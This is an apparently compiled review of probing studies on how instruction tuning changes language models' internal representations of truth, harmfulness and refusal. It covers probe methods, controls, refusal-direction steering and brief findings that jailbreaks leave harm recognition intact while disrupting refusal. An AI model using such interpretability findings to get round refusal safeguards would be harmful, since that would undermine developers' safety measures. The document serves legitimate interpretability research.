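# Layer-wise probing of factual and safety representations in instruction-tuned language models

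## How probes read the layers of a language model

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while turning input text into output text. If the probe can predict a property of the text from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful, the numbers carry information about that property. Training a separate probe at every layer shows how far into the computation the property becomes predictable.

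Much of this work concerns instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Researchers disagree about what probes of these models show. Some think tuning preserves what a model already recognised and changes only how it responds, while others think tuning creates or moves safety representations in particular layers. Sceptics argue that the probes mostly detect the wording of the prompts. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters, because outsiders cannot record the activations of a model behind a commercial interface. It is mostly unknown whether the findings apply to the largest commercial systems.

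### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special markers. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to the vector already there:

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ − 1, t) + u(ℓ, t)

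Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector at token t after layer ℓ, and u(ℓ, t) is what that layer adds to the vector it receives. Most probes read this running sum, which is called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

Each layer updates the vector at a token using only that token and earlier ones. A vector halfway through a request is therefore computed without the rest of the request, so a probe's result depends on which token it reads as well as which layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

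### From base model to chat prompt

In pretraining, a model learns to continue text from a huge corpus, which produces a base model. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example requests with good answers, followed by training on human preferences or reinforcement learning. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's Llama Team (2024) released both the pretrained and the post-trained version of its largest model. Researchers can use such pairs to run the same probe before and after tuning. If a developer also publishes the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning, researchers can separate the effect of the example answers from that of the later stages.

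Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Software puts the user's words in a template with markers that show who is speaking, and adds tokens that open the assistant's turn. Without these opening tokens, the model may continue the user's message. The table is based on a sample prompt from Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation and describes the markers in words.

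| Piece of the sequence, in order | Where a probe reads |
|---|---|
| Marker for the start of the text | |
| Header for the system role, a short system message, end-of-turn marker | |
| Header for the user role | |
| What is the capital of France? | The question mark is the **request's last token** |
| End-of-turn marker | |
| Header for the assistant role | |
| Newline | This newline is the **template's last token** |

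At the last token of the request, the model has the whole request in context, and at the last token of the template, a newline, it computes the first token of its reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compare these two positions and argue that harmfulness can be read at the first and refusal at the second. In a forum post with the same title, they explain that they looked there because chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when they removed the template tokens after the request.

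Chat templates differ between models, even between two chat models made from the same base, so the template's last token is a newline in one model and a closing bracket marker in another. A base model has no template of its own. Some researchers avoid the problem by giving every model raw text. Tsatsos (2026) did this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Two results reported for layer 15 may therefore come from different token positions.

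### The procedure

Around 2015, researchers began training classifiers of this kind on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties, according to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) put one at every layer of image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers placed throughout a system. In ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last. Belinkov's review gave the method a common notation, in which a model f produces a representation f_ℓ(x) of input x at layer ℓ, and a separate classifier g maps that representation to a property z.

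Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, followed what is now the usual sequence for language models:

1. Collect labelled inputs. They took 720 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks and 720 harmless ones from two general instruction datasets.
2. Run the model on each input and record the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token. The model's own weights stay as they are.
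3. Fit a classifier to part of the data, here 432 requests of each kind.
4. Score it on the requests it has not met, here 288 of each kind.
5. Repeat for every layer, and for any other token of interest.

Cao and colleagues then applied each probe, unchanged, to further-trained versions of the same model. This tests whether the original boundary still separates the classes, whereas fitting a new probe can only show that some boundary does.

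### Four common classifiers

Let x be an activation vector with d numbers, y its label (1 or 0), and μ₁ and μ₀ the mean activations of the two classes. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the offset b that minimise the average of −[y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))], usually plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because activations have so many coordinates. With 864 training examples and 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can perfectly fit almost any labelling of its training data, even a random one, so training accuracy is almost uninformative.

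The difference of means needs no optimisation. Its weights are

w = μ₁ − μ₀

and the score of an example is w · x. Applied to true and false statements, the formula gives the truth direction. Applied to harmful and harmless requests at the request's last token, it gives the harmfulness direction. Researchers usually compute the refusal direction from the same two sets of requests, read at a template token, so the name comes from the direction's link to the model's refusals and not from the labels behind it.

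Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argue for this simple method over logistic regression. Suppose the activations also vary along some unrelated feature whose direction is not at right angles to truth. Logistic regression then tilts its weights to cancel the interference. That helps classification, but the weights no longer point along truth itself. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) makes the correction explicit:

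w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each example's class mean. It reduces the weight on directions in which examples of the same class vary widely. When d is 4,096, Σ has over eight million distinct entries, so estimates of it from small datasets are poor.

All three are linear probes: one weighted sum, and a flat boundary. A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP). With one hidden layer it computes

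p(x) = σ(v · ReLU(Wx + a) + b)

where W and v hold weights, a and b are offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden units let the boundary bend. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, used three hidden layers of 256, 64 and 32 units, and found more signal with them than with any of the linear methods, though researchers dispute how general that advantage is.

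### AUROC and d'

Most studies report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a frozen probe can keep an AUROC near 1 even when every score falls below the probe's original threshold.

The other measure, d', is the distance between the two classes' mean scores in units of their pooled standard deviation:

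d' = (m₁ − m₀) / s

For scores that follow two Gaussian distributions of equal spread s, one measure fixes the other. Take a random positive and a random negative example. The difference between their scores is itself Gaussian, with mean d's and standard deviation s√2, and AUROC is the probability that this difference exceeds zero. With Φ as the standard normal distribution function, that gives

AUROC = Φ(d' / √2), and so d' = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

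A d' of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, 2 to 0.92, 3 to 0.983 and 4 to 0.998. Near the top of the scale, AUROC barely changes even as the classes separate further, so Cao and colleagues, whose probes started at 0.998 or higher, also tracked d'. They measured d' directly from the scores, while Tsatsos computed it from AUROC. The two methods can disagree when the scores are far from Gaussian.

The choice of classifier alone can change how separable two classes appear. Suppose the class means differ by 1 in each of two uncorrelated coordinates, and the within-class variance is 1 in the first coordinate and 9 in the second. A difference-of-means probe weights both coordinates equally and reaches a d' of 0.63 and an AUROC of 0.67. LDA gives the second coordinate a ninth of the first's weight and reaches a d' of 1.05 and an AUROC of 0.77. Because the activations are the same in both cases, measured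 separability depends on the probe as well as the layer, token and dataset.

### What the labels stand for

Studies that appear to probe the same thing often use different labels. Five are common.

| Label | What it describes | Example | Usual heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of a given statement | A sentence someone else wrote | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" is false | Factual |
| Correctness of the model's own answer | One answer the model generated | Its reply to a trivia question matches the reference | Factual |
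| Whether the question is known to the model | A question, before any answer | The model usually answers it correctly | Factual |
| Harmfulness of a request | What the user asks for | "How can I kill a person?" | Safety |
| Refusal | What the model does | The reply begins "I can't help with that" | Safety |

Studies grouped under the same heading can use labels that measure different things. Marks and Tegmark restrict "truth" to simple, uncontroversial statements and distinguish it from correct question-answering. Their labels depend only on the world, whereas a correctness label also depends on the model. Bhandari and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question and often got both right and wrong ones. In those cases, the correctness label changes from answer to answer, while a label for whether the model knows the answer stays the same. Bhandari and colleagues' labels are also noisy,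 because matching against a reference answer marks a request for clarification as an error.

A harmfulness label marks what a model should refuse, according to a person or a benchmark. To find out whether the model does refuse, researchers have to observe its behaviour. Zhao and colleagues looked for stock refusal phrases in the replies, while Cao and colleagues used two language models to sort replies into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text.

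A well-behaved chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the labels for harmfulness and refusal nearly coincide. A probe trained on such data could be detecting either property, and a "harmfulness probe" and a "refusal probe" may be the same classifier. To separate the two properties, Zhao and colleagues added harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses, then checked which class the activations for these requests resembled.

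### Standard controls

A high score has several uninteresting explanations, and no single control covers them all.

The harmful and harmless examples often come from different datasets, so a probe can learn to tell the datasets apart instead of detecting harm. Researchers check for this by testing probes on sources held out from training. When Cao and colleagues did this with their near-perfect probes, AUROC fell to between 0.83 and 0.96, even on the original models. A stricter split also helps within a single dataset. Tsatsos used XSTest, which pairs dangerous requests with innocent ones containing the same alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"), and always held out a whole group of related prompts together with its contrasts.

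To test whether a probe's AUROC could be due to chance, Bhandari and colleagues shuffled the labels 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled AUROC matched or beat the real one. They calculated p as (1 + count) / 1,001, so a result meets their cutoff of p ≤ 0.001 only if no shuffled AUROC matched or beat the real one. The test cannot rule out that the probe relies on wording, because shuffling breaks the link between label and wording along with every other link.

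In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the concern that a probe may learn the task by itself. They trained probes to label words with parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0, while an MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The control also changed which layer looked best, because probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

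The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This is too strong for harmful requests, because a probe that reacts to a few trigger words memorises very little and would look selective. Belinkov also notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. In one later adaptation of the idea, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) scored directions built to carry no information about the target property, and they still reproduced a substantial fraction of published scores.

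Probes can also be tested on an untrained network for comparison. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer model on move lists from the board game Othello and probed it for the state of each square. An MLP probe misclassified at least 25% of squares when the network had random weights, and under 2% at the best layer of the trained network. The probe's flexibility cannot explain that gap, since the same type of probe was used on both networks.

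For safety content, the most informative control is probably a text-only baseline, which is the same kind of classifier fitted to the words or characters of the prompt instead of activations. Tsatsos's best baseline reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, against 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes on four base models, and the margin was smaller on a second prompt set. Researchers can also build the data so that wording cannot help the probe. Bhandari and colleagues added "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was accurate. Every answer appears equally often with each label, so neither its length nor its style predicts the label.

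Layer-wise studies can also overstate a probe's performance by scoring dozens of layers on the test data and reporting the best, because the highest of many noisy scores is too high on average. Bhandari and colleagues instead chose the layer on separate validation data and used it for every test set. Tsatsos chose it using only training prompts. The choice for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from layer 12 to layer 23 depending on which prompts were held out, so a single "best layer" can be a very imprecise estimate.

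### Information a model holds and information it uses

A probe that passes all these checks shows that information is available in the activations, but the model may not use it. Researchers train the probe after the model and score it only on how well it predicts labels from activations, so the score doesn't show whether the information affects the model's output. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes recovered a property even though the training data had made it useless for the model's task. A probe can also score well on a network that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through an untrained network cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%.

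Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so a layer as a whole cannot hold more information about the input than the layer before it. When a probe's score rises with depth, the network has often rearranged information into a form that it can read. In a language model, the score at one token can also rise because attention brings in information from earlier tokens.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. Li and colleagues did this with a model that predicts Othello moves, editing the activations until the probe decoded a different board and then checking which moves the model predicted. Cao and colleagues did not run this test on their harmfulness probes, so they use "decodable" only to describe what information the activations contain.

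## The case that tuning keeps what a model recognises and changes its response

According to this view, a model learns during pretraining to distinguish true statements from false ones and harmful requests from harmless ones, and tuning changes what the model does with those distinctions. A chat model that declines a request would therefore be responding to something its base model could already detect. The idea predates most of the probing evidence and started as a claim about how little data tuning needs.

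### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which of many possible formats to use when replying to users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. To test it, they trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, without reinforcement learning or preference data. Human judges found its replies at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

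Thirteen of the 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malicious, and their answers partly or fully refused and explained why. After training, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. Thirteen examples can hardly teach a model what harm is, so the model probably already recognised harmful prompts and learned from the examples how to respond to them. But the test was small, and only ten of its prompts had malicious intent. The model responded safely to six of those, and was more likely to respond unsafely when the intent was implicit.

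The hypothesis was also vague, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format". Critics pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more tuning, and concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle the matter with a definition. The complexity of a task T at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance:

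C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

C(T_δ | θ) is defined the same way, except that the program may also use a model's weights θ. The hypothesis is then that C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small for many useful tasks. Nobody can compute either number exactly, but any working program gives an upper bound.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes could adapt models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to perform well on some of the tasks tested, which were mathematics, translation and instruction following. But getting a base model's best performance typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. So post-training contributes substantially even on this definition. The definition also doesn't specify what changes inside the model, because a short program can redirect a great deal of computation.

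### Harmful requests in base and chat models

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, examined what different layers do in base and chat models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained two kinds of classifier, a linear support vector machine and an MLP with one hidden layer of 100 units, to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using the last token's activations at each layer. The harmful prompts came from three safety benchmarks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. Accuracy was near chance on the token embedding, which precedes the first layer, then approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% a few layers later. The classifiers did about as well on base models as on chat models, so they concluded that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining.

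Researchers used the logit lens to find out what alignment adds. This method applies the model's final output step to an intermediate vector to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. In Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers, harmless prompts produced positive words at around layers 16 to 24, and harmful prompts produced negative ones. In later layers, these turned into the opening words of an answer or a refusal. The base version produced format words such as "answer" for both kinds of prompt.

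They also measured how uniform these guesses were across harmful prompts:

C_ℓ = (1/5) Σ f(t) / N

The sum runs over the five most common guesses at layer ℓ, N is the number of prompts, and f(t) is the number of prompts that had token t among their top five guesses. Averaged over eight middle layers, the score was 0.81 for Llama-2-13B-chat, which complied with none of the harmful prompts, and 0.25 for Vicuna-7B, which complied with 11%. Across seven chat models, the score correlated at −0.52 with compliance on plain harmful prompts and at −0.81 with compliance on jailbreaks (prompts disguised to avoid refusal). With only seven models, a correlation as strong as −0.52 would arise by chance about one time in four.

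Zhou, Yu and colleagues also tested jailbreaks in ten chat models. The classifiers distinguished jailbreaks, plain harmful prompts and harmless prompts with at least 97% accuracy within six layers, even though many of the jailbreaks worked. But the middle-layer guesses became mixed or positive. The team inferred from these results that a jailbreak leaves recognition intact and disrupts its link to refusal.

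The evidence for a link in the middle layers is better than the evidence for ethical concepts in the early ones. The early-layer classifiers may only have distinguished benchmark prompts from machine-written ones, and they could have recognised jailbreaks by the conspicuous strings or stock story framings these often contain. The near-chance score on the embedding doesn't rule this out, because the last token's vector at that stage depends only on which token it is, and a chat template makes it the same token for every prompt. No classifier could beat chance there, however much the wording differed. Researchers who think tuning builds "safety layers" can also count the middle-layer link as new structure.

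### Where factual statements take effect

Factual content allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can write true and false statements that differ by a single name. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned models on factual knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence. Its main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each in a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a version with supervised fine-tuning only.

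For factual knowledge they used causal tracing, which tests where in the network a difference between two inputs affects the answer:

1. Run the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the vector at every layer and token.
2. Run it on a false statement that differs only in its subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. Run the false statement again, but replace the vector at one layer and one token with the vector recorded there for the true statement. This replacement is called patching.
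4. Measure log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)] for the model's answer, and repeat for every layer and token.

Four solved examples came before each statement so that the model would answer TRUE or FALSE. Averaging over many pairs (238 for the city statements in Llama) showed the layers and tokens where patching moves the answer towards TRUE. In both base and tuned models, the influential tokens were the subject, the object and the last token of the prompt.

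The maps for the base and instruction-tuned Llama were nearly identical, with correlations from 0.980 to 0.998 across seven datasets. The correlations were 0.997 and 0.998 on a dataset of facts taken from the supervised version's tuning data, so direct exposure to a fact during tuning didn't seem to move it within the model. Mistral gave similar results, except on one dataset where the supervised version performed too badly for tracing to work.

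Du and colleagues call these places "knowledge-storage locations", but patching replaces activations, not weights. The maps therefore show where a difference between statements affects the answer, which may not be where the model stores the fact. The correlations also somewhat overstate how closely the maps match. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which gives any two maps many identical cells. Individual cells still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

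Du and colleagues then patched activations from one model into the other. Vectors from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but vectors from the tuned model often failed to change the base model's answer. They conclude that the old representations still work after tuning and that the tuned model has also developed new ones. This asymmetry rules out the simplest form of the view, that the tuned model represents facts exactly as its base did, but it is consistent with a weaker form, that the tuned model can still use what the base model computed.

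### One truth direction in both models

Du and colleagues computed a truth direction at layer 12 of each version of Llama. The directions from the base, supervised and instruction-tuned versions had high cosine similarity, so they pointed nearly the same way. The researchers then tested whether a probe built from one model's direction would work on another model's activations. They trained each probe on five datasets and tested it on a sixth. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the tuned model.

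| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Tuned probe on tuned model | Base probe on tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.06 | 94.65 | 95.91 |
| Spanish translations | 97.16 | 95.18 | 98.94 |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.72 | 88.73 | 92.18 |
| Classes of animals | 97.20 | 98.75 | 96.46 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.02 | 96.18 | 95.13 |
| Scientific facts | 77.05 | 82.47 | 80.86 |

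The base probe never trailed the tuned model's own probe by more than 2.3 percentage points, and it did better on three of the six datasets. It classified 81% of the city statements correctly on the base model and 96% on the tuned one. Tuning had made those statements easier to classify along a direction that the model already had.

Du and colleagues also added or subtracted the direction while the tuned model judged statements, which pushed its answers from FALSE to TRUE or the reverse. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift, the base model's direction scored 0.90 on the city statements and the tuned model's own direction scored 0.88. The two differed by no more than 0.04 on any dataset. This is stronger evidence than probe accuracy because it shows that the tuned model's later layers respond to the base model's direction.

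Du and colleagues also found that base and tuned models mostly share the neurons that seem to regulate how confident their predictions are. Of the ten such neurons they picked out in each model, eight to ten were the same in the base and tuned versions. The difference in confidence between the versions is therefore probably not due to a new set of these neurons.

### Different refusal directions

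The refusal direction did not carry over in the same way. Du and colleagues computed refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the tuned models. They then added each direction to a tuned model's activations while it processed harmless requests, and counted the refusals. Without an added direction, the tuned models refused at most 3% of these requests.

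| Tuned model | Refusals with its own direction | Refusals with the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B-chat | 68% | 27% |

Together with the truth results, this seems to fit the view that tuning keeps the base model's representation of what is true and builds a new way of responding, though there are some complications.

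Du and colleagues tried many layers and tokens in each model and kept the most effective direction. That direction came from the fourth-to-last token of the prompt in the base Llama and from the last token in the tuned one. Two directions from different tokens might differ even if tuning had changed nothing. In Gemma and Qwen, however, they used the last token in both versions, and the base directions still transferred poorly. They also added each direction at its original length, so a base direction could have failed because it was too short as well as because it pointed elsewhere.

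The supervised version of Llama is harder to explain. The base direction that barely affected the instruction-tuned model made the supervised one refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning leaves a model easy to push into refusing, and that later preference training makes it less so. Their data can't confirm this, because the supervised model was trained separately from the same base, on the public Tülu 3 dataset, and is not an earlier stage of Meta's instruction-tuned model. The difference might come from the training data as much as from the stage of training.

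Du and colleagues compared truth directions and refusal directions across models, but the safety counterpart of the truth direction is the harmfulness direction, which they did not compare. Their results therefore show that factual recognition carries over and that the refusal response changes, but not that recognition of harm carries over.

### Attributes that tuned models decline to state

If tuning changes the response but leaves the underlying content in place, a probe should be able to read content that the model declines to express. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) tests this on three chat models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. It uses numerical attributes that chat models often decline to estimate, such as the average IQ of a country. The attributes cover countries, occupations, political figures and invented names. Many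 of these quantities are ill-defined, and the paper does not treat any of the models' values as true. It tests only whether the activations predict the value a model would give if it answered.

Shrivastava and Holtzman gave each model a neutral sentence that mentioned the country or occupation but not the attribute, and fitted a linear regression to the activations at the last token. For the average IQ of a country, the predictions correlated at more than 0.8 with the tuned models' own values, which were obtained separately. They then trained probes only on the base models' activations and answers, and applied them to the tuned models' activations. For countries and for many attributes of occupations, these probes predicted the tuned models' values about as well as probes trained on the tuned models themselves.

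Transfer was much weaker for political figures and for invented names, which give a model little information. In many of those cases the tuned model's own probe also did badly, so there may have been no stable value to transfer.

The predictions also correlated with how the tuned models ranked pairs, for example when choosing which of two occupations has the higher share of women. For that attribute and for IQ, the rank correlation in the largest model exceeded 0.7. Shrivastava and Holtzman take this as a sign that the models use the information, but the evidence is weak because they reported the best layer for each attribute and didn't alter the activations to see whether the rankings changed. The "IQ" probe might also be detecting something broader that predicts several of the attributes, such as a country's wealth.

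This evidence concerns what a model still represents when it refuses, not how it decides to refuse. A model could keep its old associations about countries even if tuning rebuilt its detection of harmful requests from scratch.

### Known but answered wrongly

The most direct test of this view so far compares what a probe can read from a model with what the model answers, before and after tuning. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports this comparison for six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their tuned versions. One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes at the last token of the prompt separated true from false almost perfectly in every model, with a d' at or near 4.54, the highest value possible on the dataset. But some of the base models answered badly. OLMo 2's answers had a d' of only 0.80, and Apertus's had a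 d' of −0.88, meaning that Apertus favoured "True" more for false statements than for true ones. Supervised fine-tuning raised these figures to 3.36 and 4.54.

On affirmative statements about assorted facts, most base models already answered almost as accurately as the probes, and tuning changed their answers little. This fits the view well, because tuning helped only where a model had information it was failing to use.

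Laubrock also asked the models whether a person or an AI had written German texts. Probes trained on the base version and tested on the tuned one, or the reverse, lost at most 0.15 of d' on average at the tokens of the text. At the last token, where the answer forms, they lost between 0.7 and 1.9 in the top third of the layers. Many probes on the text tokens were at their ceiling, which could hide a small loss, but the difference between the two positions is large.

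A training experiment came closer to showing causation. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of who wrote a news text. On new news texts, the model's answers reached a d' of 4.28 with the extra examples and −0.30 without them. Probes still transferred almost perfectly between the original and fine-tuned models at the text's own tokens, so a small amount of training had drastically changed the answers while barely changing how the model encoded the text. The same examples made the model worse than chance on private chat messages (d' = −0.58), because the cues that identify AI-written news point to the opposite answer there.

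### Frozen probes and the weak point of the view

If this view is right, a probe trained before tuning and then frozen should still work afterwards at the tokens where the model processes the statement or request, but it should separate the classes somewhat less well near the end of the prompt, where the response forms. Cao and colleagues found this pattern for harmfulness in chat models after further fine-tuning, although Tsatsos found that probes can transfer between models even when the underlying direction has rotated.

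Successful transfer is weaker evidence than it seems, because a linear probe is blind to most of what tuning might change. Suppose tuning moves the activation for input x from h to h + δ(x). The frozen probe's score then changes from w · h to

w · h + w · δ(x)

Only the component of δ(x) along w affects the score. In Llama-3.1-8B that is one dimension out of 4,096, and tuning could change activations along the other 4,095 without changing any prediction. A direction can therefore transfer perfectly between two models that compute the property in different ways or use it differently afterwards.

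This happened with the negated statements. Laubrock patched activations between base and tuned versions of four models. From about the middle layers onwards, the improvement came from the tokens after the statement, as the view implies. In earlier layers, part of it came from the statement's own tokens. At layer 12 of OLMo 2, moving only those tokens' activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so fine-tuning had changed how this model encodes a negated statement, not just how it answers a question about one. In the other three models, the corresponding peak was between 19% and 45%.

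The truth direction changed too. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on simple affirmative statements got the negated ones backwards, with a d' of −1.28 and −1.43. It seems to have tracked whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After supervised fine-tuning, a probe trained the same way scored +0.69 and +3.05. Du and colleagues tested probe transfer on six datasets that contained only affirmative statements, so their test could not have detected such a change. A new probe trained directly on the negated statements could not have detected it either, because it scored perfectly in both models before and after tuning.

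## The case that tuning builds or moves safety structure in particular layers

Fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 encoded negated statements, and some researchers think tuning does something similar for safety. They think a base model may carry information about harm, but that tuning builds or moves a structure in particular layers that makes the model treat harmful requests differently. If they are right, a tuned model should show a pattern across its layers that its base version lacks, and changing the layers that hold this structure should change refusal.

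### Safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, gave the view its early form. They identified a short run of consecutive layers in the middle of aligned models as crucial for distinguishing malicious queries from normal ones, and called them safety layers. Instead of training probes, they measured how closely the activation vectors of two queries, u and v, point the same way:

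cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

This cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. According to Baek's seminar slides on the paper, the researchers paired normal queries with other normal queries, and normal queries with malicious ones, then averaged the similarity for each kind of pair at every layer. The two averages diverged in the middle layers of the four chat models they tested. Three of these models had published base versions, which lacked the pattern. Since the queries were the same, Li, Yao and colleagues attributed the safety layers to alignment training.

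The curves give only a rough location, so the researchers refined it by scaling up the parameters of a candidate block of layers and counting how often the model refused harmless questions with dangerous-looking words. They extended the block one layer at a time. Adding a layer that mattered for safety made these mistaken refusals more common, while adding an irrelevant one diluted the effect. The final blocks were layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-chat and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini, which all have 32 layers, and 6 to 11 in the 18-layer Gemma-2B-it. These are only loosely "middle" layers, since the blocks in both Llama models start less than a fifth of the way through.

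Li, Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on new data with the parameters of these layers frozen. The models gave far fewer harmful answers than after full fine-tuning, and did about as well on the new tasks. This supports the view better than the curves do, because it connects the layers to behaviour. But all four models were small, and the queries came from a private set of only 721.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduced the curves with 500 sampled pairs of each kind in Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The angle between the curves was almost zero in the earliest layers, widened steeply from the middle layers and then levelled off. The study included no base models, so it doesn't show where the pattern comes from.

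Other researchers have turned the pattern into a rule for choosing layers to train. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines the gap at layer ℓ as

g(ℓ) = [ρ_NN(ℓ) + ρ_MM(ℓ)] / 2 − ρ_NM(ℓ)

where each ρ is an average cosine similarity, for two benign prompts (NN), two harmful ones (MM) or one of each (NM). The rule selects the block, about a third of the model's layers long, in which g grows fastest. It returns a block for any model, even one whose gap grows evenly from the first layer to the last. Finding a block this way is therefore no evidence that safety layers exist.

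### Probe accuracy in base and tuned models

Researchers can also use probes to look for structure that tuning has added. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier for each of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Each classifier learns features from the activations, places two flat boundaries among them, and labels an example unsafe if it crosses either boundary. The table gives the mean accuracy over the 14 categories, in per cent, for the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a 32-layer model.

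| Layer | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
| 8 | 94.9 | 95.2 |
| 12 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| 16 | 93.8 | 92.1 |
| 20 | 95.6 | 94.9 |
| 24 | 95.1 | 91.0 |
| 28 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| 30 | 93.4 | 98.5 |
| 32 | 94.2 | 97.2 |

Uehara and colleagues measured the trend with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if accuracy rises at every step and −1 if it always falls. The correlation was 0.66 for the tuned model (p = 0.053) and −0.21 for the base model (p = 0.59). In a smaller tuned model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 81.2% at layer 4 to 89.0% at layer 28, with a correlation of 0.93 (p = 0.001). Information about safety might accumulate as a model processes a text, or tuning might concentrate it in later layers. Uehara and colleagues preferred the second explanation because the base model showed no trend.

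This inference depends on a single pair of models. The clearest trend comes from Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, but the researchers did not probe its base version, which may have the same trend. In the matched pair, the tuned model's trend narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The argument rests on the difference between the two models' correlations, and a rough test of that difference gives a p of about 0.08. The tuned model's trend also comes entirely from the last three layers in the table; over the first six, its correlation is about −0.1.

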